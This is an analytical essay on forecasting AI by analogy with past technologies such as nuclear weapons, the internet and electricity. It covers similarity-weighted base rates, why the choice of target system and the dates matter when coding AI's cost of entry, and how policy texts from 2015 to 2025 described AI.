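# Which AI should be compared with past technologies? Coding a technology that keeps changing

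## How past technologies are used to forecast AI, and where dates enter

Forecasting by analogy means estimating what a new technology will bring from what happened with older ones. People often do this with artificial intelligence, mostly informally. One person compares AI to electricity and expects it to spread slowly into every industry, while another compares it to nuclear weapons and expects a few states to keep it under guard. Both comparisons have some merit, but there is little to argue about while they stay this vague.

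A more disciplined version breaks each technology into properties, rates old and new technologies on the same properties, and gives the closest matches the most weight in the forecast. A critic can then identify a rating she disputes and work out how changing it would affect the forecast. The method is weaker for AI because AI's ratings shift within a few years, so it matters a good deal which AI the forecaster rated, and as of what date.

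### Rating technologies

An attribute is any property on which technologies can be compared. A common one is the fixed cost of entry, which is what a newcomer has to spend before producing anything. A coding is the value that a person, the coder, assigns to a technology on an attribute. Codings can run along a scale, but the simplest are binary, with 1 for high and 0 for low. Analogues are the past technologies used for comparison. An outcome is something that either happened or did not happen to each analogue and that the forecaster wants to know about AI, such as whether the technology stayed with a few producers or whether it narrowed the gap between strong and weak states.

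In *Technological change and international relations*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2019) sorts technologies into four types by their fixed costs (high or low) and the size of the civilian or private-sector role (large or small), which depends on whether companies or governments drive the innovation. Nuclear weapons, with high fixed costs and a small civilian role, are what he calls "prestige tech". The internet, with low fixed costs and a large private role, is "general purpose tech". He bases most of his argument on these two technologies. Of the other two types, civilian aircraft fit the one with high fixed costs and a large civilian market, and vaccines fit the one with low fixed costs and a small private role. The vaccine coding is debatable, since private firms make many vaccines, but it is defensible if the coder is considering who drives the work and who pays for it.

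A typology like this can be used to forecast once someone attaches outcomes to its types. Drezner, for example, claims that general purpose tech has a greater levelling effect than prestige tech, because cheap, commercially driven technology soon reaches the countries that were behind. Anyone who accepts this and codes AI as cheap and commercially driven should expect AI to narrow gaps in power.

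Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, of the AI company DeepMind, think the levelling claim is wrong. Their article *Engines of power* (2023) compares how electricity and the submarine changed the armed forces of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Both technologies entered military use in the same period, so differences in military culture or in the rivalries of the time cannot explain why their effects differed. Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines and pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it never got the full benefit of electrification because its civilian electrical industry was weak. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base, which may well be the militaries already ahead. The study compares only two technologies, and the Russian contrast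 involves only two countries, so it makes the mechanism plausible without establishing how often it operates.

Ding and Dafoe define "general purpose" differently from Drezner. Their criteria are continual improvement, use across a wide range of sectors, and strong dependence on complementary changes in other technologies. They do not include cost of entry. By these criteria, the computer is general purpose but aircraft are not, because aircraft engines have too narrow a range of uses. Two coders can therefore both label AI "general purpose" after rating different attributes. Coders also need to define the outcome, adoption, with care. Ding and Dafoe do not consider an army to have adopted electricity if it has only bought a single electric dynamo. A looser definition would make the same history look much more like levelling.

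There is some evidence that this kind of structure can improve forecasts. In Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the case being forecast, and matched the analogies' outcomes to the possible outcomes of that case. An administrator then derived the forecast mechanically. Over eight conflict situations, these forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, against 32 percent for experts working unaided, who did little better than chance. This is a real gain, but it comes from a small set of cases, and the experts were predicting the decisions of parties to a conflict, which is very different from predicting the course of a technology over decades.

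### Weighting the analogues by resemblance

Suppose a physician wants to estimate the chance that a treatment will work for a new patient. The success rate among all her past patients combines people of every age and heart condition, but if she counts only those who match the new patient exactly, there may be very few or none. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) uses this example to motivate a compromise, which is to count all the past patients but give more weight to the more similar ones.

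The forecaster of AI is in the physician's position, with technologies for patients. The resulting number is a similarity-weighted base rate, the share of analogues in which the outcome occurred, with closer analogues weighing more:

p = Σ s(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ s(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the list of codings for AI and xᵢ the list for the i-th analogue. The term yᵢ equals 1 if the outcome occurred for that analogue and 0 if it did not. The function s gives the similarity of two lists of codings, always as a positive number. A convenient choice is

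s = exp(−k d)

where d is the sum of the differences between the two technologies over all attributes, and k sets how steeply the weight falls as the difference grows. An analogue that matches AI on everything has d = 0 and weight 1. With k = 1, each full step of difference on a binary attribute divides the weight by about 2.7.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) connect weighting by resemblance with kernel methods, a family of statistical techniques from the 1950s, and with the psychological theory that people classify new things by comparing them with remembered examples. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, David Schmeidler and their co-authors added a set of conditions under which a reasoner must use the formula. Billot and colleagues proved the result for probabilities over three or more possible outcomes, and Wang (2019) later strengthened the proof in a comment on *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted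 Frequencies*. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) covers the prediction of a single number and extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes, the case that matters for most questions about technology.

The most important condition concerns pooling evidence. If two separate bodies of cases each make one answer more likely than another, then the two combined must also make it more likely. Gilboa and colleagues give an example where this fails. Take five observations in which y equals x, from (1, 1) up to (5, 5), and ask for y when x is 6. Each observation alone favours 5 over 6, but anyone who sees that the five lie on a straight line will say 6. The formula cannot give 6, because a weighted average always falls within the range of the values it averages. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not detect trends and that it suits a reasoner who pools cases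 without a theory of what produced them.

If an outcome never happened to any of the past technologies compared with AI, its similarity-weighted base rate is zero, however AI is coded.

*Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function* (Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2004) justifies the exponential form of s by adding five requirements to the averaging formula. First, only the differences between codings matter. Second, a case counts for less as it moves further away. Third, any two points influence each other equally. Fourth, moving all the cases further out along one line, with the gaps between them unchanged, does not change the prediction. Fifth, a value observed at a point has its greatest relative influence at that point. Together these requirements imply that similarity has the form exp(−n), where n is a norm, a measure of length that obeys a few standard rules. The sum of attribute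 differences multiplied by a positive k is a norm, so the formula above is a special case of the theorem.

The first requirement needs the most care with technologies. Under it, a forecaster who rates fixed cost on a scale from 0 to 1 must treat the step from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to the step from 0.8 to 0.9. If she thinks the top of the scale, where only the richest states and firms can pay, decides who takes part, she has to build that into the scale itself.

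None of these theorems determines the value of k or which attributes should get extra weight. Gilboa and colleagues would estimate both from data, choosing the values that bring the formula's prediction for each past case, based only on earlier cases, as close as possible to what happened. An attribute that made no difference then gets a weight near zero. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, by Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, proposes defining objective probabilities as frequencies weighted in this way. The procedure makes sense for house prices, where there are many sales to learn from. A list of major technologies has dozens of entries at best, and coders disagree about some of them, so in this field k and the attribute weights are mostly a matter of judgement. Billot and colleagues say in the 2005 paper that they intend the formula for large databases;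 with a single past case, it assigns probability 1 to that case's outcome.

### One coding changed, one forecast reversed

The following example is only illustrative, since four analogues are far too few for a serious forecast. The outcome is "still confined to a few producers a generation later", and we stipulate that it occurred for nuclear weapons and civilian aircraft but not for vaccines or the internet. Each coding lists fixed cost first and civilian role second, and k is 1.

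| Analogue | Coding | Confined to a few producers? | Weight if AI is (0,1) | Weight if AI is (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | (1,0) | yes | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Civilian aircraft | (1,1) | yes | 0.368 | 1 |
| Vaccines | (0,0) | no | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Internet | (0,1) | no | 1 | 0.368 |

If AI is coded (0,1), for low fixed cost and a large civilian role, the internet matches it exactly and gets weight 1. Civilian aircraft and vaccines each differ on one attribute, and nuclear weapons differ on both. The two "yes" cases, civilian aircraft and nuclear weapons, have a combined weight of 0.503 out of 1.871, which gives a 27 percent chance that AI will stay with a few producers. If only the first digit changes, so that AI's fixed cost is coded as high, civilian aircraft become the exact match, the "yes" cases weigh 1.368 out of the same total, and the forecast rises to 73 percent.

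The civilian-role attribute doesn't affect the forecast in this example. AI coded (0,0) also gets 27 percent, and AI coded (1,0) also gets 73 percent, because the stipulated outcome is perfectly correlated with fixed cost. With real analogues the correlation would be weaker, and both attributes would probably matter somewhat.

The forecast also depends on other choices. At k = 0 every analogue counts equally, so the forecast is 50 percent however AI is coded. The two codings of AI give 38 and 62 percent at k = 0.5, and 5 and 95 percent at k = 3, where the nearest match gets almost all the weight. Replacing the summed differences with straight-line distance changes the forecasts little, to 31 and 69 percent. Dropping an analogue matters more. Without civilian aircraft the forecasts fall to 9 and 42 percent, so changing the coding no longer raises the forecast above one half, although it still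 multiplies the probability more than fourfold.

### Which AI, and as of when

Two coders rating AI's fixed cost of entry in February 2025 could reasonably have given opposite answers, depending on which use of AI they had in mind. That month, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) described a small number of private companies as clearly dominating the creation of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A coder thinking of building such models would have had good reason to write 1, for high. A coder thinking of a dentist's office that starts using a finished chatbot would have had equally good reason to write 0, for low.

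The Review treats the dominance as an exception to the usual tendency of technologies to spread, and describes two kinds of exception. One occurs when a technology first appears, before it has properly begun to spread. The other occurs when innovation depends on scale. If the concentration in 2025 was due to newness, a forecaster with a question about 2050 should not carry it forward, and the coding that leads to 27 percent looks better. If it was due to scale, it may well last, and the coding that leads to 73 percent looks better. The implications of the concentration therefore depend on its cause and on how far ahead the question lies.

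A usable coding therefore needs to state its target system, the AI it describes. Deployed systems are the AI in ordinary use at a given date, such as the dentist's chatbot. Near-term frontier systems are the most capable models that the coder expects within about one to three years. Transformative AI is a hypothetical technology whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can inspect it, so coding it depends more on argument than coding deployed systems does.

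A coding also needs three dates. The coding date is the day the coder assigned the value. The reference date is the date whose technology she was describing. The question date is the date or period in which the forecast event would happen or fail to happen. These dates can easily differ. A coder working in March 2025 might describe the models she expects in 2027, for use in a forecast about who will be producing AI in 2050. The reference date can also be in the past, as when present-day coders rate the AI of 2015.

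Suppose a file contains two entries, "AI, fixed cost: 0" and "AI, fixed cost: 1", with no further detail. The technology may have changed between them, one coder may have had deployed systems in mind and the other the frontier, or one may have been thinking about a question thirty years off. A reader can't tell which from the file. In the four-technology example, the entries lead to 27 and 73 percent. Someone who did not know the history might take this for a disagreement about AI and average the two results to get 50 percent, which is the same figure the analogues give when nobody codes AI.

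The mathematics can account for dates. Billot and colleagues (2005) require that the order of cases in the database make no difference, so a case does not count for more merely because it comes later in the list. They defend this by arguing that a good description of a case can include when it occurred. Gilboa and colleagues likewise allow time to be an attribute, so that recent cases count as closer. If the forecaster leaves out the date, the formula treats a coding of AI from 2015 and one from 2025 as equally current.

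Analogues have reference dates too, and forecasters forget them more easily because the histories feel finished. The internet is coded (0,1) for the commercial network of later decades, but in 1975 its forerunner was a US Defense Department project, and a coder describing that network might have put the civilian role at 0. Changing that digit in the illustrative table, with AI still coded (0,1), raises the forecast from 27 to 41 percent.

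## How AI was described in 2015, around 2020 and since 2024

The texts discussed here compare AI with older technologies and span ten years, from an open letter of July 2015 to an academic paper of October 2025. Campaigners, policy researchers and academics wrote them for different purposes and without a shared codebook, meaning written rules for what counts as, for example, a high cost. A difference between two of these codings is therefore weak evidence that AI itself changed in the meantime. The texts are better evidence of which AI people had in mind when they called it cheap, expensive, general or dangerous.

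### The texts and their dates

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at an international AI conference on 28 July 2015. The letter's signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons that pick and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The top of the institute's web page gives 9 February 2016 as the publication date, but a note further down gives the July date, as does a copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015). A coder who used the date at the top of the page would be wrong by half a year.

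By the time of that copy, 20,171 people had signed, 2,981 of them researchers in AI and robotics. Each person signed a whole text that somebody else had drafted, including the sentence about costs, and most presumably did so because they favoured the ban. The researchers' signatures are therefore not 2,981 independent ratings of autonomous weapons.

The Belfer Center at Harvard published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, for American security policymakers. It draws lessons for AI from four earlier military technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech).

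The texts from around 2020 treat AI more as an ingredient than as a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) had already likened it to the combustion engine and electricity. Drezner placed it within his four types in June 2019. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likened the military use of AI to the military use of computers or electricity, and found neither alarming in itself. CSET (2021), a security research centre at Georgetown University, warned strategists against thinking that AI merely makes aircraft, businesses and nations a little faster and stronger.

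Three texts date from 2024 or later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments could use control over computing hardware to regulate AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) dealt with AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing.

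The table below converts their prose into codings. This took some judgement, as did the verdicts in the last column, which are as of October 2026.

| Source | Coding date | AI actually described | Attribute | Value | Does the value hold today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | July 2015 | Autonomous weapons, feasible "within years" | Cost of materials | Low, well below nuclear weapons | Yes for small armed drones; does not apply to large models |
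| Allen and Chan | July 2017 | Military tools that use machine learning | Cost to the user | Falling, towards the reach of weak states and non-state actors | Yes for tools on open sale |
| Allen and Chan | July 2017 | AI research of the day | Civilian role | Large | Yes |
| Allen and Chan | July 2017 | Future AI | Effect on national security | At least equal to nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotech | Open |
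| Drezner | June 2019 | AI at an unspecified later date | Fixed cost | Low, "eventually" | Yes for using AI; no for building frontier models |
| Stanley Center | May 2020 | AI as an addition to existing systems | Generality | High, like computers or electricity | Yes |
| CSET | July 2021 | AI over the longer term | Effect on competition between great powers | Foundational | Open |
| Sastry and colleagues | February 2024 | Training of frontier models | Fixed cost | High, comparable to uranium enrichment | Yes |
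| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | Advanced AI, up to superintelligence | Destructive potential | High, comparable to nuclear, chemical and biological technology | Nobody can check it yet |
| Makrehchi | October 2025 | AI in general, including released models | Barrier to entry | Far lower than nuclear technology | Yes for running a released model |
| Makrehchi | October 2025 | Production of frontier models | Concentration | High | Yes |

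Two attributes, one of them generality, hardly changed over the decade. Everyone who described AI as a whole called it general. The Stanley Center repeated a formula for business applications, "Take X and add AI," and applied it to every part of the military, from logistics to training. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that AI reaches virtually every sector. This agreement is partly to be expected, since a writer who sets out to describe AI as a whole will naturally find many uses for it. The signatories of 2015, by contrast, were describing things like an armed quadcopter. A coder using Ding and Dafoe's criteria would probably not call that quadcopter general purpose, just as Ding and Dafoe don't call aircraft general purpose.

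The civilian role has been similarly stable. Allen and Chan observed in 2017 that private funding for AI far exceeded that of the US government, and in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues found that powerful corporations were financing the largest projects.

The coding of AI's effect depends on how far ahead the writer was looking. Allen and Chan saw "significant potential" for national security in the AI of 2017, but compared only future progress with nuclear weapons. CSET made a similar division, warning partly about costs and accident risks that strategists overlook when they adopt present-day AI, but mostly about the longer term, when AI could change what gives a state power.

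### Cost of entry, from the quadcopter to the data centre

Cost is the attribute on which the codings conflict. Read in order without the third column, the table's cost entries wrongly suggest that AI started cheap in 2015, stayed cheap or got cheaper until 2019, became as expensive as uranium enrichment in 2024, and became cheap again in 2025.

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons said that, unlike nuclear weapons, they "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials." It therefore predicted that all significant military powers would mass-produce them, that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow," and that they would eventually reach the black market. The cost of materials is a sensible proxy for the cost of entry with nuclear weapons, because getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium is most of the difficulty, but it is a poor proxy when the difficulty lies in software.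 A state may need years of engineering before its quadcopters can tell a soldier from a farmer, and the letter doesn't estimate what that would cost. The signatories were also thinking of buyers with military budgets, at least at first.

Allen and Chan considered how AI affects the cost of other activities. In one example, once companies sell long-range package delivery by drone, a weak state or an armed group may gain a kind of precision strike that used to require an advanced air force. They expected the same in cyberattacks, where software could do work that needs many skilled people, making long hacking campaigns easy to buy on the black market. In both examples, AI is cheap for the attacker because someone else has already paid to develop it.

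Both texts code AI as cheap but draw opposite conclusions about a ban. The signatories cite the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers, which they regard as successes. Allen and Chan cite the 1899 treaty against aerial bombing, which states soon abandoned, and conclude that outright bans on AI in national security are unrealistic. Each side picked the precedents that favour its view. A forecaster using a similarity-weighted base rate would have to weight all of these cases, and the forecast would depend on whether an autonomous drone is more like a bomber or nerve gas.

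It is also unclear how low cost should change that forecast. Cheap weapons are usually thought harder to ban because more people can make them, but a leading power also has less to gain from a weapon that its poorer rivals can afford. In Allen and Chan's own history of biotech, the United States moved from developing bioweapons aggressively to voluntary restraint as they became cheaper and simpler.

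Drezner's 2019 coding of AI was a forecast. He wrote that AI "could eventually" join the low-cost technologies, which leaves open what it cost at the time. He also argued that technology and world politics influence each other, which complicates assigning any single value for cost. Sastry and colleagues describe how, by 2024, governments were restricting sales of computing hardware to competing countries. These restrictions raise the cost of entry for a company in one of those countries but not for one in California, so a coder needs to know where a new company is based.

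### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues gave the most detailed comparison in the table. They discuss computing power, or compute, which they count as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects. Developers need thousands of them for a large training run, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and a few firms control several steps of chip manufacture.

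The analogy compares uranium enrichment with AI development stage by stage. Miners extract uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. For AI, factories turn materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which ends up above or below some level of capability. Both chains take a long time, need a lot of capital and can yield safe or harmful products. Inspectors could in principle monitor each stage. Both have a numerical measure of quality, the degree of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

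AI looks more concentrated than nuclear technology on one attribute, the number of suppliers. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

Sastry and colleagues describe several limits of the analogy. A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for customs officers to find. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow set of uses, while a capable model has many.

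The difference between AI and nuclear weapons that matters most for cost is that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it, can be published. People who knew how to design a nuclear weapon have often been unable to get one because they lacked the material. With published weights, a person with moderate expertise can avoid the expense of training, since running a model takes much less compute than training one.

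This last point explains most of the apparent conflict between the 2024 coding and Makrehchi's of 2025. Makrehchi says that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once somebody has released the weights or the know-how has reached open communities. In effect, he compares building a bomb with copying a model, while Sastry and colleagues compare producing the material for a bomb with producing a model. They agree that production is expensive and copying is cheap. Makrehchi also finds what he calls democratization at the usage layer and concentration at the production layer, so he codes AI as both open and closed in the same paper.

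Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare the strategic weight of chips to that of uranium, and say that building superintelligence takes projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also worry that terrorists could misuse openly available models. A newcomer faces a very high cost to build the most capable system but may face a low cost to do damage with an existing one.

If release is what lowers the barrier, the cost of entry for a particular model can fall from very high to very low on the day its developer publishes the weights, without any improvement in engineering. Codings of older technologies seldom have to allow for such a jump. For example, a nuclear power could not give every state a copy of its enriched uranium in a day.

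### Two cost series that run in opposite directions

Figures support coding AI as either cheap or expensive. On the cheap side, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Companies charge for the use of models by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a word or part of one. A million tokens at the GPT-3.5 level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of about 286, halving roughly every three months. For a text the length of a novel, around 100,000 tokens, it went from two dollars to less than a cent.

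Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nine doublings multiply spending by about 500. If that rate held during the 23 months of the price series, training spending nearly quadrupled while the price of GPT-3.5-level text fell by more than 99%.

Sastry and colleagues estimated that if the trend in training costs continued, training a single state-of-the-art system in 2032 would cost about 2.2 percent of US GDP, comparable to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. At the economy's approximate 2024 size of $29 trillion, that is roughly $640 billion. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues note that nobody would spend so much on training unless the returns were immense, and they report doubts about whether chips can keep improving at the old rate. Their analysis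 is good evidence that frontier training was expensive and getting more so in 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2032.

The two series measure different purchases. The token price is what a customer pays for each use, and it may be above or below the cost of providing the service. Training expenditure is what a developer pays before it has anything to sell, so it is a fixed cost of entry only for those who want to produce models. For a business that only uses models, like the dentist's office mentioned earlier, running costs have collapsed. GPT-3.5 was a leading model in 2022 but is far from that now, so its price matters less and less to anyone whose work needs the best available system.

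Sastry and colleagues expect the cost of training a system that matches an older one to fall as chips and algorithms improve, so that a capability which only a few rich developers have at first spreads to developers with less compute. Rich developers can use the same improvements to build a more capable system instead of a cheaper one. The most advanced systems can therefore become more expensive to train even as it becomes cheaper to match any earlier system.

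A small example shows how quickly the codings separate. Suppose the best system today costs F to train, that spending at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, and that the cost of matching any given system falls by a factor a each year. After t years,

cost of the frontier system = F · gᵗ

cost of matching today's system = F / aᵗ

Suppose a frontier system costs $100 million today (F) and that the cost of the frontier doubles each year (g = 2), as Hendrycks and colleagues report. Assume also, for this example, that the cost of matching a given system falls to a third each year (a = 3). After three years, the frontier system costs $800 million, and a newcomer can match today's system for about $3.7 million. A coder who treats anything above $50 million as high would then correctly code the frontier as 1 and today's system as 0. The cost of matching today's system falls below $50 million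 after about eight months.

The choice of threshold matters much less here than the choice of target system. With a threshold of $10 million, the value for today's system changes after about two years instead of eight months. With any threshold between $3.7 million and $800 million, the two codings disagree in year three. A disagreement like this was enough to reverse the forecast in the earlier four-technology example.

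### Three reasons why codings differ

Codings of AI from different years can differ because the technology, the target system or the coders' standards for assigning values changed. All three changed between 2015 and 2025, and the texts give some basis for guessing how much each contributed to the differences.

The token price series is the best evidence that the technology changed. It holds the level of ability and the unit fixed, so most of the fall must come from cheaper delivery, with perhaps some contribution from competition between sellers. Training expenditure is harder to compare across years because each year's largest training run produces a different system, but it consistently measures the cost of being at the frontier. A coder who rated the fixed cost of frontier models in 2015 and again in 2024 would have had good reason to raise the value. None of the early texts in the table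 contains such a rating, so this change does not explain any pair of entries.

Changes of target explain much more. The signatories of 2015 described weapons and Sastry and colleagues described the training of large models, and both codings could have been correct in either year. Sastry and colleagues restrict themselves to deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, because it predominates in current systems. They concede that this biases their analysis towards finding compute important, since older techniques such as classical planning need much less of it. They also mention specialised systems that achieve impressive results with far less compute than frontier models. A coder who had picked one of those systems in February 2024, the month Sastry and colleagues made the comparison with uranium, would have coded fixed cost as "low".

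The writers' purposes explain much of their choice of which AI to describe. People who want to ban a weapon describe the weapon, and people who want to regulate AI through chips describe the AI that needs the most chips. Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually open about this. They consider electricity, ordinary software and the printing press as analogues, but reject them because those comparisons "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI." This is a reasonable way to write a strategy paper, but a forecaster has to rate AI first and then find out which past technologies it resembles, because an analogue chosen to stress danger can't also be evidence that AI is dangerous.

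Changes in standards are harder to spot, because writers rarely state the standard and can use the same word, such as "cheap", for different ones. With cost, it helps to look for who is supposed to be able to afford the technology. For the signatories of 2015, this was mainly any significant military power. Allen and Chan had weak states and non-state actors in mind, and Sastry and colleagues were worried about an individual with some knowledge of machine learning. A programme that costs $50 million is cheap by the 2015 standard but unaffordable for the individual of 2024.

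Makrehchi's adoption figures are a clearer case because the standard changes within a single comparison. He ranks AI as the fastest technology to spread, ahead of personal computers, the internet and smartphones. For personal computers he counts owners, who made up around 10 percent of the world's population by the mid-1990s. For AI he counts hundreds of millions of users within one to two years, and adds billions more who meet it indirectly through search engines and office software. His personal computer figure does not include indirect users, such as people whose bank used one. 400 million direct users of AI would be about 5 percent of the world's population, half the share he gives for personal computers. AI still comes out fastest on that count, because it took a couple of years and the personal computer took nearly two decades. But the direct users alone do not support his claim that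 AI has also spread most broadly.

Makrehchi also comes closest to saying what would change his mind. He proposes five tests for whether AI is still developing as earlier technologies did. One is whether compute, energy and data remain limiting factors, and another is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Coders could reapply these tests every year. But he sets no thresholds, so two people could easily disagree about when a school system has been overwhelmed.

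These reasons can also combine, as they do in the difference between Drezner's 2019 coding and the 2024 comparison with uranium. Drezner gave a low cost for some later date and Sastry and colleagues gave a high cost for the present, so the two may be compatible. Between 2019 and 2024, training budgets also grew and attention moved to large models. Sastry and colleagues were looking for something governments could control, which probably made them more interested in high costs than Drezner was. The texts don't show how much each reason contributed. To find out, coders would have to rate the systems of 2019 and 2024 by the same written rules.

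## The case for describing the AI systems in use today

Coders who rate the AI systems in use today can look up evidence for their ratings. If a coder says that a dentist's office can start using a chatbot at little cost, anyone who doubts her can check the seller's price list. Two coders who disagree about a model they expect in 2028 have no price list to check, and may be unable to settle the question until then. Forecasters who want reproducible codings therefore have good reason to start with deployed systems.

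Describing the AI systems in use today also makes the comparison with past technologies fairer, because coders rate those technologies on what they did once people had them. When Drezner codes the internet as having low fixed costs, for example, he is describing a network that companies and households had joined. If AI is coded from its developers' expectations, part of any difference between it and the older technologies is the usual gap between expectations and results. The comparison is still imperfect, because the internet's record is decades longer.

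In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods), and adoption and diffusion (people taking up the products and organisations adapting to them). They argue that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so a better model changes little until someone builds a product with it and other people change how they work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall and gives little weight to skills that are harder to test.

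If this argument is right, a forecaster of AI's social effects should rate the systems that people have adopted, except where systems can act on the outside world before release. She can also measure something at each stage. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, lists benchmarks, uplift studies (which test whether professionals do realistic work better with AI), surveys of use and economic indicators.

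### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement that AI is normal technology to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. Coding the systems in use today supports the description well, the prediction somewhat and the prescription hardly at all.

Coders can check a description of the AI systems in use today against evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail badly in this kind of work. A tool for predicting sepsis from the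 medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. On this evidence, a coder could reasonably rate AI as of 2024 high on availability and low on intensity of use.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, based on past technologies, chiefly electricity. It cites the economic historian Paul David, according to whom the productivity gains from electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line, and then change how they hired, trained and supervised people. Coding AI as it is today supports this argument by showing that AI, like early electricity, is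 widely available but lightly used.

The rest of the argument is an assumption that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Rating today's systems cannot establish that future systems will learn the way the cars did.

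In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that some readers had warmed to their view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release, and they say a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. This leaves adoption as the evidence that could change their minds, and a coder of deployed systems can track it. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

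The prescription that governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies depends on how much harm mistakes would do and how much people value adaptability relative to prevention, neither of which is a property of a chatbot. A reader could accept every fact about how AI is used today and still want stricter rules for fear of what comes next.

A forecaster shouldn't use "normal" as a coding, either. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, and they count electricity and the internet as normal. If every analogue has the same value on an attribute, it multiplies all the weights in the similarity formula by the same factor, which cancels out.

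### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, ask which class of past innovation generative AI belongs to. Their classification does separate the analogues, by their effect on growth. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread through workplaces, but growth returned to its earlier rate once everyone had it. The electric dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it was a general-purpose technology, meaning that it was widely adopted, led to many further innovations and kept improving. These criteria are close to Ding and Dafoe's. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, so its effect on growth could also last.

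They restrict the question to generative AI because they think "AI" covers too many things for a coherent discussion of productivity. They find substantial evidence for both the dynamo and the microscope comparisons. They say it is too early to be confident about whether the technology will raise productivity across the whole economy.

The evidence on AI adoption is mixed. Around June 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 9 percent of US firms used AI of any kind, while the consulting firm McKinsey had earlier reported 72 percent in a survey made up mainly of large corporations. Between 1 and 4 percent of job postings mentioned AI skills, depending on the definition, and that share had already risen around 2017, before generative AI had much practical use. However, 92 percent of US programmers were using AI tools by June 2023.

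Baily and colleagues apply a strict standard for continuing improvement. Building a bigger model at greater expense doesn't count, because productivity rises only when the same inputs achieve more. Their best figure is that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. This is strong evidence because it measures exactly what the standard requires.

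The evidence on knock-on innovation is a long list of examples, including programming assistants, software that turns doctors' dictation into clinical notes and an interface for the people who balance electricity grids. Some examples concern older kinds of AI. JPMorgan Chase reported in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that contract-review software had saved 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. The list also doesn't show how many knock-on innovations are enough, since even the light bulb presumably prompted a few.

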